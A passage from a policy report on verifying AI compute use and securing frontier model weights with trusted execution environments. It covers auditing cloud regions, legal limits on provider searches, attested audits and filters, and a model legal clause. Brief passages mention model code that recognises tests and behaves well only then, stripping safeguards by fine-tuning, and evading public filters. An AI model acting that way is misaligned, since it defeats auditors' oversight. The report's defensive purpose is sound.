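The recording of permitted work is the weak point. If it omits something the operator legitimately does, the monitor raises constant false alarms and the auditor soon notices. But if the operator secretly trains a model during the recording, the monitor can learn to treat training as normal and raise no alarm later. The auditor therefore has to supervise the recording, repeat it on several days and occasionally run known training jobs to check that the alarm works. These tests can still miss a fault if hidden training jobs look more like the permitted work than the known ones do.

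An alarm shows only that the GPU did something that did not match its declaration, which could be running a weather forecast or a new version of the serving software. An auditor should therefore treat an alarm as a reason to ask questions, not as proof of a violation. The test also used only one GPU and a model with 168 million parameters, a tiny fraction of the size of a covered model.

Network meters can add to this evidence, even if the operator encrypts the traffic, because training on many servers produces heavy, regular traffic. But this signal is getting weaker as developers find ways to train with less communication. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites one distributed run, INTELLECT-1, whose machines synchronised only once every 38 minutes.

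### Memory challenges and recomputation

If a GPU is serving the model its operator has declared, that model's weights should be in its memory. Gloria Z suggests testing this by requesting a quick calculation that uses the weights. A GPU that had to fetch them from elsewhere would return the result too late. This test can expose an operator that has swapped in another model, but it shows only what was in memory at that moment. Also, a GPU with 192 gigabytes of memory and 125 gigabytes of declared weights has 67 gigabytes left for something else.

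Recomputation tests whether the declared work happened. The operator commits to hashes of its inputs and outputs, and the auditor later picks some jobs at random and runs them again in a separate TEE. If a job needs much less compute than the operator declared, the difference may have gone to hidden work. When 1% of entries are false, a random sample of 300 has about a 95% chance of including at least one of them. The auditor should give larger jobs a higher chance of selection, because an operator could otherwise put all the false compute into one entry among thousands.

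Recomputation can verify only the entries in the log, so it has to be used alongside the inventory. It also requires the operator to keep the inputs for a while, which conflicts with promises to delete users' conversations immediately.

### What auditors can use now

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates most of these methods by how close they are to practical use, but it does not rate memory challenges or recomputation separately.

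| Method | Rating in April 2026 |
|---|---|
| Billing and usage records | Deployable now |
| Physical inspection | Deployable now |
| Power monitoring | Deployable now to find large loads; near-term to identify AI work |
| Automatic classification of workloads | Deployable now with a cooperative operator; near-term against a dishonest one |
| Customer identity checks | Near-term |
| Chip registry | Near-term |
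| Location checks based on signal delays | Near-term |
| On-chip compute meters | Needs research |
| Proof of a workload's properties from a TEE | Needs research |

The rating for TEEs is slightly too pessimistic. It is based partly on the claim that GPU TEEs cannot yet protect workloads that run on several GPUs, but eight-GPU Blackwell servers now do this.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* rates the feasibility of compute accounting as medium and estimates that it would take less than a year to develop. Those estimates seem reasonable for a cooperative cloud provider but optimistic for a hostile one. Ansari found that some commercial technology already existed for 15 of 20 methods for governing inference, but rated none of the methods adequate against a highly capable state that was running the model itself.

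### Work spread across providers and countries

Catching a customer that splits a covered workload among providers requires combining the providers' records. Each provider could send the regulator the customer's verified owner, the type of chip and the number of hours used, and the regulator would add up each owner's total. The providers would not need to see one another's customer lists or send any of their customers' code or data.

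The regulator could then require a declaration when the combined total reached a set fraction of the threshold. If each provider applied the 7 million GPU-hour warning suggested earlier only to its own sales, a customer could buy 4 million GPU-hours from each of three providers without triggering it.

Regulators in different countries would need an agreement to exchange these totals and a common way to identify companies. They would still lack totals from providers in countries that refuse. Distance currently limits how much a developer can gain from splitting a workload across countries. Start-ups have trained models of up to 10 billion parameters across continents over ordinary internet connections, but it is unclear whether such methods can keep up with the largest models. If they can, sharing records will matter more than inspecting any single data center.

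### An audit of one cloud region

A cloud region is a group of data centres that a provider runs in one area. Suppose a region has 10,000 GPUs in 1,250 servers, and the rule applies to models above 10^26 FLOP. The provider keeps 1,100 servers in the secure mode and rents out the other 150 as ordinary machines. An auditor could proceed as follows:

1. **List the chips.** Inspectors compare purchase and delivery records with the servers on the floor, including spares, and record each chip's identity.
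2. **Limit the ordinary servers.** The 150 ordinary servers provide about 10.5 million GPU-hours a year. Even at full 8-bit speed, a run of 10^26 FLOP needs nearly 14 million, so nobody could complete one on them within a year.
3. **Account for every hour.** The region has 7.2 million GPU-hours in a 30-day month. The provider assigns each one to an attested job, an ordinary rental, idle time or a repair, and the auditor compares the result with the billing records.
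4. **Challenge the protected servers.** The auditor requests attestations at random times and investigates any server that does not answer.
5. **Check the meters.** Sealed power and network meters show whether activity roughly matches the schedule. The auditor runs known jobs to test the alarms.
6. **Repeat some of the work.** The auditor recomputes a random sample of declared jobs, weighted by size.
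7. **Trace the keys.** Developers provide their key-service logs, and the auditor checks that every machine that received a key to a covered model was on the list of protected servers. The auditor also searches the developers' storage for unencrypted copies of the weights.
8. **Add up the customers.** The regulator combines the region's rental records with those from other regions and providers.
9. **Report what is left.** If 1% of the month's hours remain unexplained, that is 72,000 GPU-hours, enough for about 2.6 × 10^23 FLOP at full 16-bit speed.

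Most of these checks use existing records and equipment. The power alarms and recomputation are the least proven, so a regulator could start without them and add them after trials. Tracing the keys is the most important step for preventing theft, because it is the only one likely to find a covered model on a single unprotected server. Tracing still depends on the developer's honesty, since a developer that kept a second copy of the key could decrypt the weights without leaving a log entry.

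The auditor should keep a running total of unexplained compute across months. A monthly gap of 2.6 × 10^23 FLOP is far too small for a run of 10^26 FLOP, but four such gaps would total more than 10^24 FLOP. The regulator should also add together the gaps from every region that the same company controls.

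## Keeping oversight possible when the provider cannot look inside

An auditor can account for every GPU-hour and still not know whether the protected jobs did any harm. Suppose a company rents protected servers to host a licensed copy of a covered model, removes the model's safeguards by fine-tuning, and uses it to break into hospital networks. If the hospitals complained, the cloud provider could not search the server's memory for evidence, so a rule meant to prevent theft of the weights can also obstruct an investigation of the company.

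The provider loses less than this example suggests. According to *Governing Through the Cloud*, providers generally cannot keep or inspect customers' code and data even on ordinary servers, because they designed their services that way. The developer usually checks conversations for abuse and can still do so inside the TEE. The provider mainly loses the ability to look inside in an emergency or under a court order. That matters most when the developer is the suspect, or when the system hides users' questions from the developer too.

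### Which of the provider's roles survive

*Governing Through the Cloud* argues that governments should use cloud providers as intermediaries, much as they use banks to detect money laundering. A few providers serve many developers and control the machines. The paper proposes that providers act as securers, who protect models and data; record keepers, who store information about customers and their usage; verifiers, who check what customers declare; and enforcers, who cut off customers that break the rules.

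The secure mode affects these roles differently:

| Role | If the provider sees only metadata |
|---|---|
| Securer | Survives, and guarding the building remains essential |
| Record keeper | Can still show who rented which machines and when, but has no readable content to give investigators |
| Verifier of identity | Survives |
| Verifier of a job's type and size | Survives in part, using billing, power and network data, but loses most readings from inside the GPU |
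| Verifier of code, data or model | Needs help from inside the TEE |
| Enforcer against a customer | Survives, since the provider can still stop the job |
| Enforcer against a particular model | Needs help from inside the TEE |

Providers can use metadata to identify large training runs more reliably than misuse. Someone who uses a model to find flaws in software may need a lot of inference, but such usage probably would not stand out to a provider, according to *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026). Even for training runs, *Governing Through the Cloud* warns that a 5% error rate may be too high. If ten of a provider's 1,000 large jobs were covered runs, a classifier with that error rate would flag about 50 harmless jobs alongside the covered runs.

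### What US law lets a provider look for

A government could order providers to inspect their customers' workloads. In the United States, such an order would raise issues under the Fourth Amendment, which bars unreasonable searches by the government. The amendment doesn't restrict a company that searches for its own reasons, so whether it applies would depend largely on whether the provider counts as the government's agent.

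*Compute Monitoring* (Lu 2025, Harvard Journal of Law & Technology) explains that the Supreme Court has set no clear test for when a company that carries out a search counts as an agent of the government. Some federal appeals courts ask whether the government knew about the search and accepted it, and whether the company meant to help the government. The appeals courts for the Sixth and Eighth Circuits treat a company as an agent if it performed a public function, acted under government compulsion or cooperated with the government.

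The closest precedents concern child sexual abuse material. Federal law requires online platforms to report such material when they discover it, but not to search for it. In *United States v. Miller* (2020), the Sixth Circuit held that Google was not a government agent when it scanned users' files, because no law had compelled the scanning. Lu concludes that a rule requiring providers to report dangerous training runs they already know about would probably not make them government agents, but a rule requiring them to search customers' data might. A provider could say it was enforcing its own terms of use, but a court may not believe this if the monitoring began only when the law required it.

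If the provider searches for its own reasons, officials can review its findings without a warrant, but they may not search further than the provider did. In 2021, the Ninth Circuit ruled against investigators who had opened files that Google's software had flagged but no employee had viewed. The Fifth and Sixth Circuits have allowed similar reviews. An automatic alert about a customer's model could therefore be enough to let officials examine the underlying data in some parts of the country but not others.

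The amendment also protects only what people can reasonably expect to keep private. Lu compares encrypting data to locking a briefcase and argues that customers who choose confidential computing have deliberately concealed their data. The legal scholar Orin Kerr argued in 2001 that encryption is more like writing in a foreign language, which gives the writer no right to stop the government from translating the text. Lu cites the reply that people can learn a language but can't guess an encryption key. Courts have not settled the question for data in the cloud.

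Under the third-party doctrine, people generally lose this protection for information they voluntarily give to a company. Lu expects the doctrine to cover records of how much compute a customer bought but not the customer's encrypted data.

Lu's article predates *Chatrie v. United States*, which the Supreme Court decided on 29 June 2026. The court held, six to three, that police conduct a search when they obtain phone location data through a "geofence" warrant, despite the third-party doctrine (WilmerHale's *The Fourth Amendment Moves to the Cloud* (2026)). It left a lower court to decide whether the warrant was reasonable, according to the Wisconsin State Public Defender's *SCOTUS holds that cell phone user has reasonable expectation of privacy* (2026). The digital rights group EFF, which filed a brief in the case, reads the decision as treating records generated by phone apps as the user's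 own.

*Chatrie* strengthens the argument for protecting content and makes the status of metadata slightly less certain. But the court was concerned that location data can reveal a person's family, politics and religion. A company's total rented GPU-hours reveal nothing of that kind, although a log of one person's chatbot requests might.

Contract terms could give the provider permission to search, but courts disagree about how much those terms allow. The Sixth Circuit held in 2010 that an internet provider's right to access emails did not end its customers' expectation of privacy. In 2014, a New York court treated a clear warning that the provider would actively help the police as consent, but not a passing reference to law enforcement. In 2020, a federal court in California held that a user had consented to Microsoft's scan of his stored files by accepting its terms.

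The Amazon, Microsoft and Google terms that Lu examined contain no such warning. A drafter who wants to rely on consent should therefore require a clause that specifies the check, the information that leaves the TEE and who receives it.

Lu also argues that forcing a provider to build a backdoor would violate the First Amendment by compelling it to write code that contradicts its promises to customers. Apple made a similar argument against the FBI in 2016, but the FBI got into the phone another way and the court never decided the question. A stronger practical objection to a backdoor in this rule is that a thief could use it to steal the weights.

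### Putting the inspector inside the TEE

A regulator can oversee a workload without a backdoor by having an approved program check it inside the TEE. The program reads the decrypted data but releases only its result, such as a test score or the number of blocked requests. The regulator can use attestation to verify that the approved program started.

This makes the check less intrusive but doesn't remove the constitutional question, because the law may still be compelling a search. Lu expects courts to see such tools as reducing the burden on providers. A clear contract clause would help too.

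### Attestable Audits

Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, present a working prototype for safety tests in which the developer and the auditor don't trust each other. The developer wants to keep its weights secret. The auditor wants to keep its questions secret, because a developer that knew them could train its model to pass. The system has three stages:

1. **Preparation.** If the model is too large for the TEE, a program inside the TEE compresses it. The TEE then signs a statement linking the hash of the original model to the hash of the compressed copy.
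2. **Audit.** The developer and the auditor each verify the TEE and send it their encrypted files. The TEE runs the tests in a sandbox, a closed-off area that stops untrusted code from interfering with other programs. It releases one overall result and publishes a signed record tying that result to the hashes of the model and tests.
3. **Use.** A TEE that serves the model to the public shuts down if the model's hash doesn't match the audited one. Each answer comes with an attestation linking it to the question, the model and the audit result. A user who receives a harmful answer can therefore prove to a regulator that the audited model produced it.

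The team tested Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an openly available 8-billion-parameter model, in Amazon's Nitro Enclaves. These ran on CPUs, so the team compressed the model to 4 bits per parameter. It used 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks: MMLU (multiple-choice questions), XSum (summaries) and ToxicChat (messages that include attempts to provoke toxic answers). It repeated the tests outside the enclaves, on CPUs and on an NVIDIA L40S GPU, which ran the model at 16 bits.

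| Measure | TEE, 4 CPU cores | No TEE, 4 CPU cores | No TEE, 8 CPU cores | No TEE, GPU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 3.54 | 202 |
| Cost per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $3.01 | $0.12 |
| Correct MMLU answers | 51.4% | 52.6% | 48.6% | 58.9% |
| Similarity to reference summaries | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.58 |
| Toxic answers | 2.4% | 2.0% | 1.7% | 2.6% |

With the same number of cores, the TEE reduced speed by about 10%. It roughly doubled the cost because it needed a larger machine, part of which was reserved for the host. Most of the remaining cost came from using a CPU instead of a GPU. An audit that generates 100,000 tokens would take about 15 hours in the TEE and just over eight minutes on the GPU.

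At the paper's own prices, the TEE cost about 48 times as much as GPU inference. The paper's summary gives a figure of 21.7 times, but this matches the four-core CPU without a TEE. Schnabl and colleagues expect a version with confidential GPUs to cut the overhead to as little as five times. The single-GPU losses of 4% to 39% described earlier suggest it could be lower still.

The test results are a weaker guide to how well the method would work for a frontier model, because the tests used a small model and the audit scores only the compressed copy. Compression can weaken a dangerous ability, so the original may be more capable than its copy's score suggests. The preparation stage proves where the copy came from but can't show that it behaves like the original. Later fine-tuning changes the hash, so the developer would have to repeat the audit after each update.

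The published protocol lacks protection against replayed messages and a way to replace keys, both of which a real system would need. It also relies on memory encryption to stop attackers with physical access, although TEE.fail showed that this is unsafe on current Intel and AMD servers. In the prototype, users must also trust Amazon. Running the audit on several companies' TEEs would let users choose which company to trust, but a flaw in any one of the TEEs could expose the weights and the questions.

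### Attested filters and tamper-evident logs

Unlike an audit, which tests a model before people use it, a filter checks requests as they arrive. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (2026) describes a system that runs a publicly available safety filter and a developer's private AI agent inside the same TEE. An open-source wrapper passes every message through the filter, including the agent's requests to use tools. The TEE signs a new attestation for each response, so the user can confirm that the filter ran while the agent's workings stay private.

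A filter of this kind could help in the hospital example. Ansari points out that controls outside a model can remain even if fine-tuning removes the safeguards inside it. If the original developer released the decryption key only to a TEE running the approved filter, the company could not remove the filter and still obtain the weights. But the attestation would not show that the filter recognised every harmful request, and if the filter were public, attackers could practise evading it on their own copy.

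Tamper-evident logs keep a record for later investigators. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (Bicakci, 2026) proposes one for a public agency that uses a language model to help score grant applications. The TEE would sign a record containing the score, the time, hashes of the application, and measurements of the model and scoring rules. The agency would add the record to a log in which cryptographic hashes link the entries, so an auditor could detect any later change or deletion. The paper presents a design but no prototype. An AI service could record safety alerts in the same way, but the log would not show whether an alert had been left out.

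Developers' own plans are also worth following. *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI* (2026) cites one example, OpenAI's white paper *Private Safety Processing Overview* (September 2026).

### Objections to attested checks

Whoever approves the checking program decides what it looks for. A developer could choose a weak filter, and an agency could quietly change its own list of approved programs. Bicakci recommends that an independent body keep that list. But filters need frequent updates as attackers find ways around them, and an outside body may approve updates too slowly. A reasonable compromise would let the developer install an urgent update immediately, record it in a public log, and remove the update if the regulator objects. Keeping the filter separate from the rest of the software would leave the regulator with less code to review.

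Secret model designs are harder to audit. If a model's code is public, Schnabl and colleagues can include it in the program that the TEE measures and keep only the weights secret. If the design is also secret, the developer has to supply code that the auditor cannot read. The sandbox prevents that code from altering the audit, but the code could still recognise the test and behave well only while being tested. Checking the hash later would not expose this, because the code would be unchanged. Auditors can make tests harder to recognise by keeping the questions secret and mixing them with ordinary requests. For the most dangerous models, a regulator may still need a trusted person to inspect the design.

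The most serious objection is that governments could use attested checks for surveillance. A filter that detects weapon designs could, after a small update, detect criticism of the government. Encryption would not protect users because the filter reads their messages after decryption. *Governing Through the Cloud* acknowledges that governments could misuse expanded reporting requirements.

Supporters can reply that attestation makes such a change easier to detect, because the new filter would have a different measurement. The rule could also limit what the filter reports. These protections are useful if the public can inspect the code and its list of prohibited content, but much weaker if a government can require a secret list, since attestation would then prove only that the program used the list it received. The rule should require that the categories the filter looks for be public and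 that an independent reviewer check any details that must stay secret.

The filter's mistakes could expose private conversations even if the government acts in good faith. On a service with 100 million requests a day, a false-alarm rate of 0.1% would flag about 100,000 harmless ones. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* suggests keeping logs only when a highly precise detector finds a particular kind of misuse. The regulator should normally receive only totals, and investigators should need separate legal authority to read a conversation.

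### The choice for a drafter

A drafter could choose full secrecy, in which the provider keeps only the records it needs for operations and billing. This gives users the most privacy. It is acceptable when someone else can investigate abuse, but a poor choice if the developer is under suspicion.

A metadata-only rule would require the provider to verify customers' identities, keep usage records for a fixed period and cut off customers when the regulator lawfully orders it. Providers can already do this, and the rule carries the least constitutional risk, according to Lu's analysis. It is the best starting point for a rule against weight theft because it keeps a way to trace and stop a customer without giving anyone new access to the weights.

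Attested checks make sense when a regulator needs to know what a model can do or whether its safeguards are running. Pre-release audits should come first, because they use the auditor's own questions and don't expose users' conversations. A regulator should test these audits on a frontier-sized model before making them compulsory. Continuous filters are harder to justify where the developer already monitors for abuse and the regulator trusts it to do so. They are most useful where neither the provider nor the developer can read the conversations, or where a company hosts someone else's dangerous model and could remove its safeguards.

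## Writing the requirement into law, standards and contracts

As of October 2026, no law in force appears to require confidential computing for large AI workloads, and the closest thing to a requirement is one line in an appendix to an EU code. The EU's AI Act requires adequate cybersecurity for models with systemic risk, and California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish how they secure unreleased weights, but both let the developer choose the method. The New York and Illinois laws do not take effect until 1 January 2027.

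### The EU's Code of Practice

The European Commission released its Code of Practice for general-purpose AI in July 2025 to help developers comply with the AI Act. The Safety and Security chapter applies only to models with systemic risk, mostly those above 10^25 FLOP. In *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, Samwald, Bengio and colleagues list the security measures that signatories agree to take. One, intended to prevent unauthorised access to model parameters during use, is "implementing confidential computing as appropriate, using hardware-based, and attested trusted execution environments".

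The words "as appropriate" give signatories a lot of discretion. A signatory may replace a listed measure with one that achieves the same objective, if it justifies the choice in a report to the AI Office, the Commission body that supervises these models. But it could also argue that confidential computing is not yet appropriate for a 10,000-GPU training run, and that it therefore doesn't have to justify leaving it out. That argument should weaken over time, because signatories also accept that they will often have to adopt at least the state of the art. Once several developers serve their models from TEEs, a competitor will struggle to argue that the technology is inappropriate for inference.

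The measure covers "unreleased" parameters. These appear to include the parameters of models that customers already use over the internet, because the security commitment lasts until the developer publishes the weights or securely deletes them. A model is exempt if it is less capable than one that anyone can download, which is close to the release rule suggested earlier for older models.

Samwald and colleagues also call for a register of every device that stores the weights, limits on output rates and regular inspections of data centres. One measure in the Code falls short of RAND's conditions for SL4, because it has developers store encryption keys on a Trusted Platform Module, a security chip usually fitted to the motherboard. RAND's conditions require the key for the weights to exist only inside the TEE. The Code also doesn't specify who checks the attestation, so a developer can check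 its own servers, and this is enough only if the goal is to prevent theft.

Developers do not have to sign the Code and may show that they comply with the Act in other ways, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains. Signing is not conclusive evidence of compliance, and the binding duty comes from the Act, which the Commission has been able to enforce since August 2026. Developers that do not sign therefore still have to show that their security is adequate. A signatory that serves a frontier model without confidential computing should expect the AI Office to ask why.

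CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, suggests that the chapter may shape expectations outside Europe too. Whether it does so for confidential computing will depend on how strictly the AI Office interprets "as appropriate". artificialintelligenceact.eu's *An Introduction to the Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI* describes the Code as a stopgap until European standards arrive, in August 2027 or later. Companies that follow those standards will be presumed to comply with the AI Act, whereas following the Code gives no such presumption. The standards are therefore the better place to seek a firm requirement in Europe.

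### Technical documents a rule could borrow from

Two drafts from NIST, the US standards agency, are relevant, though neither binds private companies. Bartock and colleagues published one in May 2026 and took comments until 13 July. It describes a prototype that runs an encrypted model on sample health data, using the sequence of attestation and key release described earlier. A regulator could turn the procedure into a test that every inference service has to pass. The prototype doesn't cover training, and its three designers describe it as only one possible solution. One of them works for Intel, which sells the technology.

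*AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026) compares AI data centres with scientific supercomputers, for which NIST already has security guidance. The July draft, open for comment until 25 September, is a threat analysis meant to inform later guidelines. It covers the computers, storage and networks but not the building, power and cooling systems, supply chain or staff, which NIST leaves to a related project. A company could therefore follow the eventual guidelines and still have no protection against someone who fits an interposer to a memory module. Private organisations may use the guidance voluntarily. It would most likely become binding on them through government contracts, because NIST writes minimum requirements for federal systems.

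The most demanding document is *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a preliminary draft (version 0.1) from a non-profit task force. Security staff from frontier laboratories helped shape it. The task force wants developers to be able to reach RAND's highest security level by 2028 or 2029, and it has concentrated on measures that take years to prepare. The draft assumes an attacker equivalent to 1,000 experts working for years with a budget of up to $1 billion.

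The draft would require an AI accelerator to protect itself even if the host is hostile. The accelerator would have its own factory-installed identity key and would store its keys where the host cannot reach them. It would block the host's access to its memory before decrypting incoming data, and restore access only after encrypting the results. It would also encrypt its links to other accelerators, run only signed code, and resist tampering wherever unencrypted data exists, including in its computing cores and memory.

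Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that current products don't meet this standard. NVIDIA's Blackwell GPUs rely on the CPU's TEE for memory isolation and for checking code, and vendors exclude physical attacks from their security guarantees. Existing chips also can't prevent "composition attacks", which chain operations that are each permitted. For example, one approved program might copy weights into a results buffer and another might send out the buffer's contents.

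Two ways to prevent composition attacks have been proposed. Ascend-CC, a research design from 2024, has the accelerator's firmware attest to the sequence of tasks as well as to each program. Alternatively, developers could merge many small operations into a few larger ones and verify that no combination of them leaks data. This doesn't need the chip vendor's help but makes the software harder to write.

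The SL5 draft would be a poor template for a rule about cloud services. It requires a network with no outside connection, so a public chatbot could not run on it. Each group of machines that holds weights must stay within one facility, and large transfers between facilities must travel on encrypted disks. The task force admits that this may make training across several sites infeasible. The draft's accelerator controls are more useful, because governments and large customers could ask vendors to build those features into future chips.

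RAND's SL3 is a set of benchmarks in the 2024 study and does not appear to have become a standard of its own. The study introduces confidential computing only at SL4, so a law or contract that just demands "SL3" would not require a TEE.

### Choosing the instrument

A government could impose the requirement by statute, attach it to export licences or public contracts, offer legal protection to companies that comply, or rely on voluntary promises.

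| Instrument | Whom it reaches | How the government enforces it | Main weakness here |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statute | Every developer above the threshold | Fines and orders to suspend work | Slow to pass and to amend |
| Export licence condition | Operators of controlled chips abroad | Refusing or withdrawing licences | Does not cover domestic data centres |
| Public procurement | Companies that sell to the government | Ending the contract | Developers can decline the business |
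| Safe harbour | Companies that want legal certainty | Withdrawing the protection | May protect a company whose security failed |
| Voluntary commitment | Companies that make the promise | Mostly through publicity | Companies can rewrite the promise |

Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025), in *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, studied seven American security regimes, including those for nuclear plants, chemical sites and health care, and interviewed experts. Based on judgement rather than measurement, they rate government-enforced standards high for security and compliance but expect them to burden industry the most. Approval for federal use rates medium for security, compliance and burden. Industry-run certification ranks below federal approval for security because a body that depends on voluntary members may weaken its standards to attract them. Self-regulation rates low for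 security and compliance but leaves companies free to choose their own practices.

Legislation is the best way to require confidential computing for training runs, because governments rarely commission them. For inference, procurement contracts are quicker, since agencies already buy access to models. But a developer could satisfy an agency by putting only the government's copy of the model in a TEE and leaving the same weights on thousands of ordinary servers. The contract should therefore cover every copy. Contracts are optional, though, so a developer that finds this too expensive can refuse.

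Export licences can apply to data centres abroad, where the local state may be the attacker. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion rule of January 2025 would have extended licensing of advanced chips to most of the world and controlled exports of the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations. It attached security conditions to authorisations for large data centres. The Commerce Department announced in May 2025 that it was rescinding the rule, just before most companies had to comply. Hardware takes years to design, so a vendor is unlikely to build a feature for a rule that may be withdrawn within months.

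Ordinary export controls also apply mainly when a chip moves, which leaves a gap when a foreign company rents one over the internet. The Remote Access Security Act, which the House of Representatives passed in January 2026 and sent to the Senate, would let the government control that access. Confidential computing could make such controls harder to enforce, because the secure mode prevents the provider from checking whether a banned company is training a model on rented GPUs. A licence that requires the secure mode should therefore also require identity checks and usage records.

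The American AI Exports Program offers an incentive rather than a requirement. President Trump ordered its creation in July 2025 to promote packages of American chips, models and software, and the Commerce Department sought public comments that October. The order lists security measures for models as part of each package but doesn't specify any. Officials could give preference to packages that run frontier models in an attested secure mode. That would help buyers who want protection from thieves, though a foreign government would still have to trust American vendors.

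Safe harbours are less suitable. A safe harbour treats a company as having met a general duty, or limits its liability, if it follows a specified practice. A safe harbour for confidential computing could protect a developer that collected valid attestations but ignored an unguarded server room. A narrower version would count attestation as evidence of reasonable care but leave courts and regulators free to consider everything else.

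Developers' own safety frameworks are the easiest instrument to adopt and to weaken. Google DeepMind's framework, for example, recommends security levels from RAND's scale for particular dangerous capabilities. However, California's SB 53 requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish and allows the state to fine those that don't. A large developer that wrote confidential computing into its framework would therefore make a promise that California could enforce, at least until the developer revised the document.

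### What belongs in the cloud contract

A developer can put many of these requirements in its contract with a cloud provider today. The provider can promise to supply servers in the secure mode, identify each CPU and GPU, report when someone opens a rack, give notice of firmware updates and admit an auditor. These promises matter even under a statute, because the developer can't keep a list of approved machines without the provider's help.

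Money is a weak remedy if the provider breaks its promises, because cloud contracts usually cap the provider's liability and no payment would recover stolen weights. The contract should therefore require the provider to warn the developer early and give the developer a right to move its work elsewhere. That right only helps if another provider has suitable hardware available.

### A model clause

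The following clause is for a rule against the theft of model weights. It puts the lasting duty in the law and the fast-changing details in a schedule, a separate list that the regulator can update.

1. **Who must comply.** This clause binds any developer that trains, or plans to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations. It also binds anyone else who can decrypt that model's weights, and any cloud provider that rents them machines for the work.
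2. **Which workloads.** The clause covers every job that trains such a model or decrypts its weights, whatever the size of the job. Fine-tuned, compressed, merged and backup copies count as the same model. The regulator may add a smaller model that tests show to be dangerous. Weights that their developer has lawfully published are outside the clause.
3. **Which mode.** Every processor and accelerator that handles decrypted weights must run in a hardware secure mode that keeps out the machine's operator, with debugging off. The schedule lists the protections required and the minimum firmware versions.
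4. **What evidence.** A server may receive the key only after passing a fresh attestation tied to the current connection and to an identified machine. The developer must repeat the check daily, keep the results for two years and answer the regulator's own challenges.
5. **What exceptions.** The regulator may exempt named hardware for up to 12 months if no accepted mode can run the job. The developer must use substitute safeguards that the regulator has approved. The regulator must publish how many exemptions it grants and for how long.
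6. **What happens on failure.** The developer must refuse the key to a server that fails. If the server already holds weights, the developer must isolate it at once and clear it within 24 hours unless it passes a second check. The developer must report suspected theft within five days. The regulator may order corrections, impose rising fines and, for serious or repeated breaches, suspend the work.

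The five-day limit matches the one Samwald and colleagues set for a first report of a serious breach, including the theft of weights. The graduated penalties resemble those Mitch and colleagues outline for a government-run scheme, which would also include inspections and independent attempts to break in. A provider should be liable only for what it controls, such as the condition of its machines and the accuracy of its list. It can't see inside the TEE, so punishing it for a customer's lie would push it to demand the access the rule is meant to remove.

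The time limits and record-keeping periods are starting points, and a regulator should test them on a real service before fixing them.

### Applying the clause to three jobs

The developer of the trillion-parameter model, which trains on 10,000 GPUs for 289 days, knows in advance that the run will reach 10^26 operations, so the clause applies from the first day. All 1,250 servers must run in an accepted mode and be on the list of approved machines. Checkpoints count as copies, so the developer must encrypt them with keys that the provider can't reach. This requirement needs to be explicit because existing standards don't adequately cover the integrity of checkpoints or access to them, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI*.

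Daily checks would produce 361,250 results over the run. If one check in 1,000 failed by accident, the developer would get about five false failures every four days, so the clause allows a second check. If that fails too, the developer can remove the server, insert a spare that has passed attestation and resume from the last checkpoint. Encrypting all traffic between the servers is not yet practical, so the developer would need an exemption for it, with a locked site and a limit on outgoing data in the meantime.

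After training, the developer serves the model from many eight-GPU servers, and the clause covers each one because it decrypts the weights. Current Blackwell servers can comply, so they need no exemption. If AMD released firmware to fix a serious flaw, the regulator would raise the minimum firmware version in the schedule, and the developer would restart its servers in batches to keep the service running.

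Whether the clause covers a small fine-tuning job depends on the model used. Suppose a hospital spends four days adapting a model on one eight-GPU server. If it starts with an openly published model, the clause doesn't apply and the hospital has nothing to file. If it starts with a licensed copy of the covered model, the full clause applies, even though the job adds only about 10^21 operations. The hospital could avoid the work of complying by using the developer's fine-tuning service. Hospital staff would upload their examples and never hold the weights, and the developer would have to comply instead.

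Some fine-tuning methods save only a small file of added weights. That file is useless without the original model, so the clause could exempt it when it is stored separately. Patients' records might still be recoverable from it, but protecting them is a matter for privacy law.

### Phasing in the duty

The rule should apply to inference first because the hardware is ready and an inference service puts copies of the weights in more places than training does. Research is also starting with inference. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes SL5 facilities for trained models only, with one-way network links and strict separation between parts of the system. A building that only serves models doesn't have to support the constant changes and heavy traffic of a training run.

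A workable timetable would count from the day the law takes effect:

| Stage | Date | New duty |
|---|---|---|
| Stored weights | 6 months | List every copy and encrypt it with keys that the provider cannot reach |
| Inference | 12 months | Serve covered models only in an accepted mode |
| Training within servers and racks | New runs from 24 months | Use the secure mode wherever the hardware supports it |
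| Traffic between training servers | 12 months after a public demonstration at scale | Encrypt all of it inside the TEEs |
| Resistance to physical attack | After outside tests of suitable chips | Buy only resistant chips for new sites |

The definition of inference must include the developer's own use of the model. Thiergart and colleagues expect more of the value of frontier models to come from research inside the company, where a model helps to build its successor. If the first deadline covered only public services, the newest and most valuable weights could be kept on servers without confidential computing for months before release. Reinforcement learning is harder to classify because it is part of training, but the model generates its attempts by inference. The servers that run this inference should follow the training timetable, since they receive new weights throughout the run.

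A limit on outgoing data, like the one RAND recommends at SL4, can partly fill the gap left by delaying the duty for training workloads. The limit has to be enforced in hardware so that an intruder can't simply switch it off. It works only if the data that legitimately leaves the cluster is much smaller than the weights, and it doesn't stop someone from carrying out a disk.

Because one stage of the requirement takes effect only after a public demonstration, a developer that wants to avoid the duty has a reason not to publish a successful run. Governments could pay for a demonstration on a smaller model, and the law could require the regulator to review the evidence every year, even if no company has published a result.

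The EU Code phases in its measures differently, by letting developers add security as a model becomes more capable. This makes sense for measures that are quick to adopt, but it is risky for a secure mode, because a developer that learns in the eighth month of training that its model is dangerous can't easily rebuild the cluster to support that mode.

### Objections to a mandate

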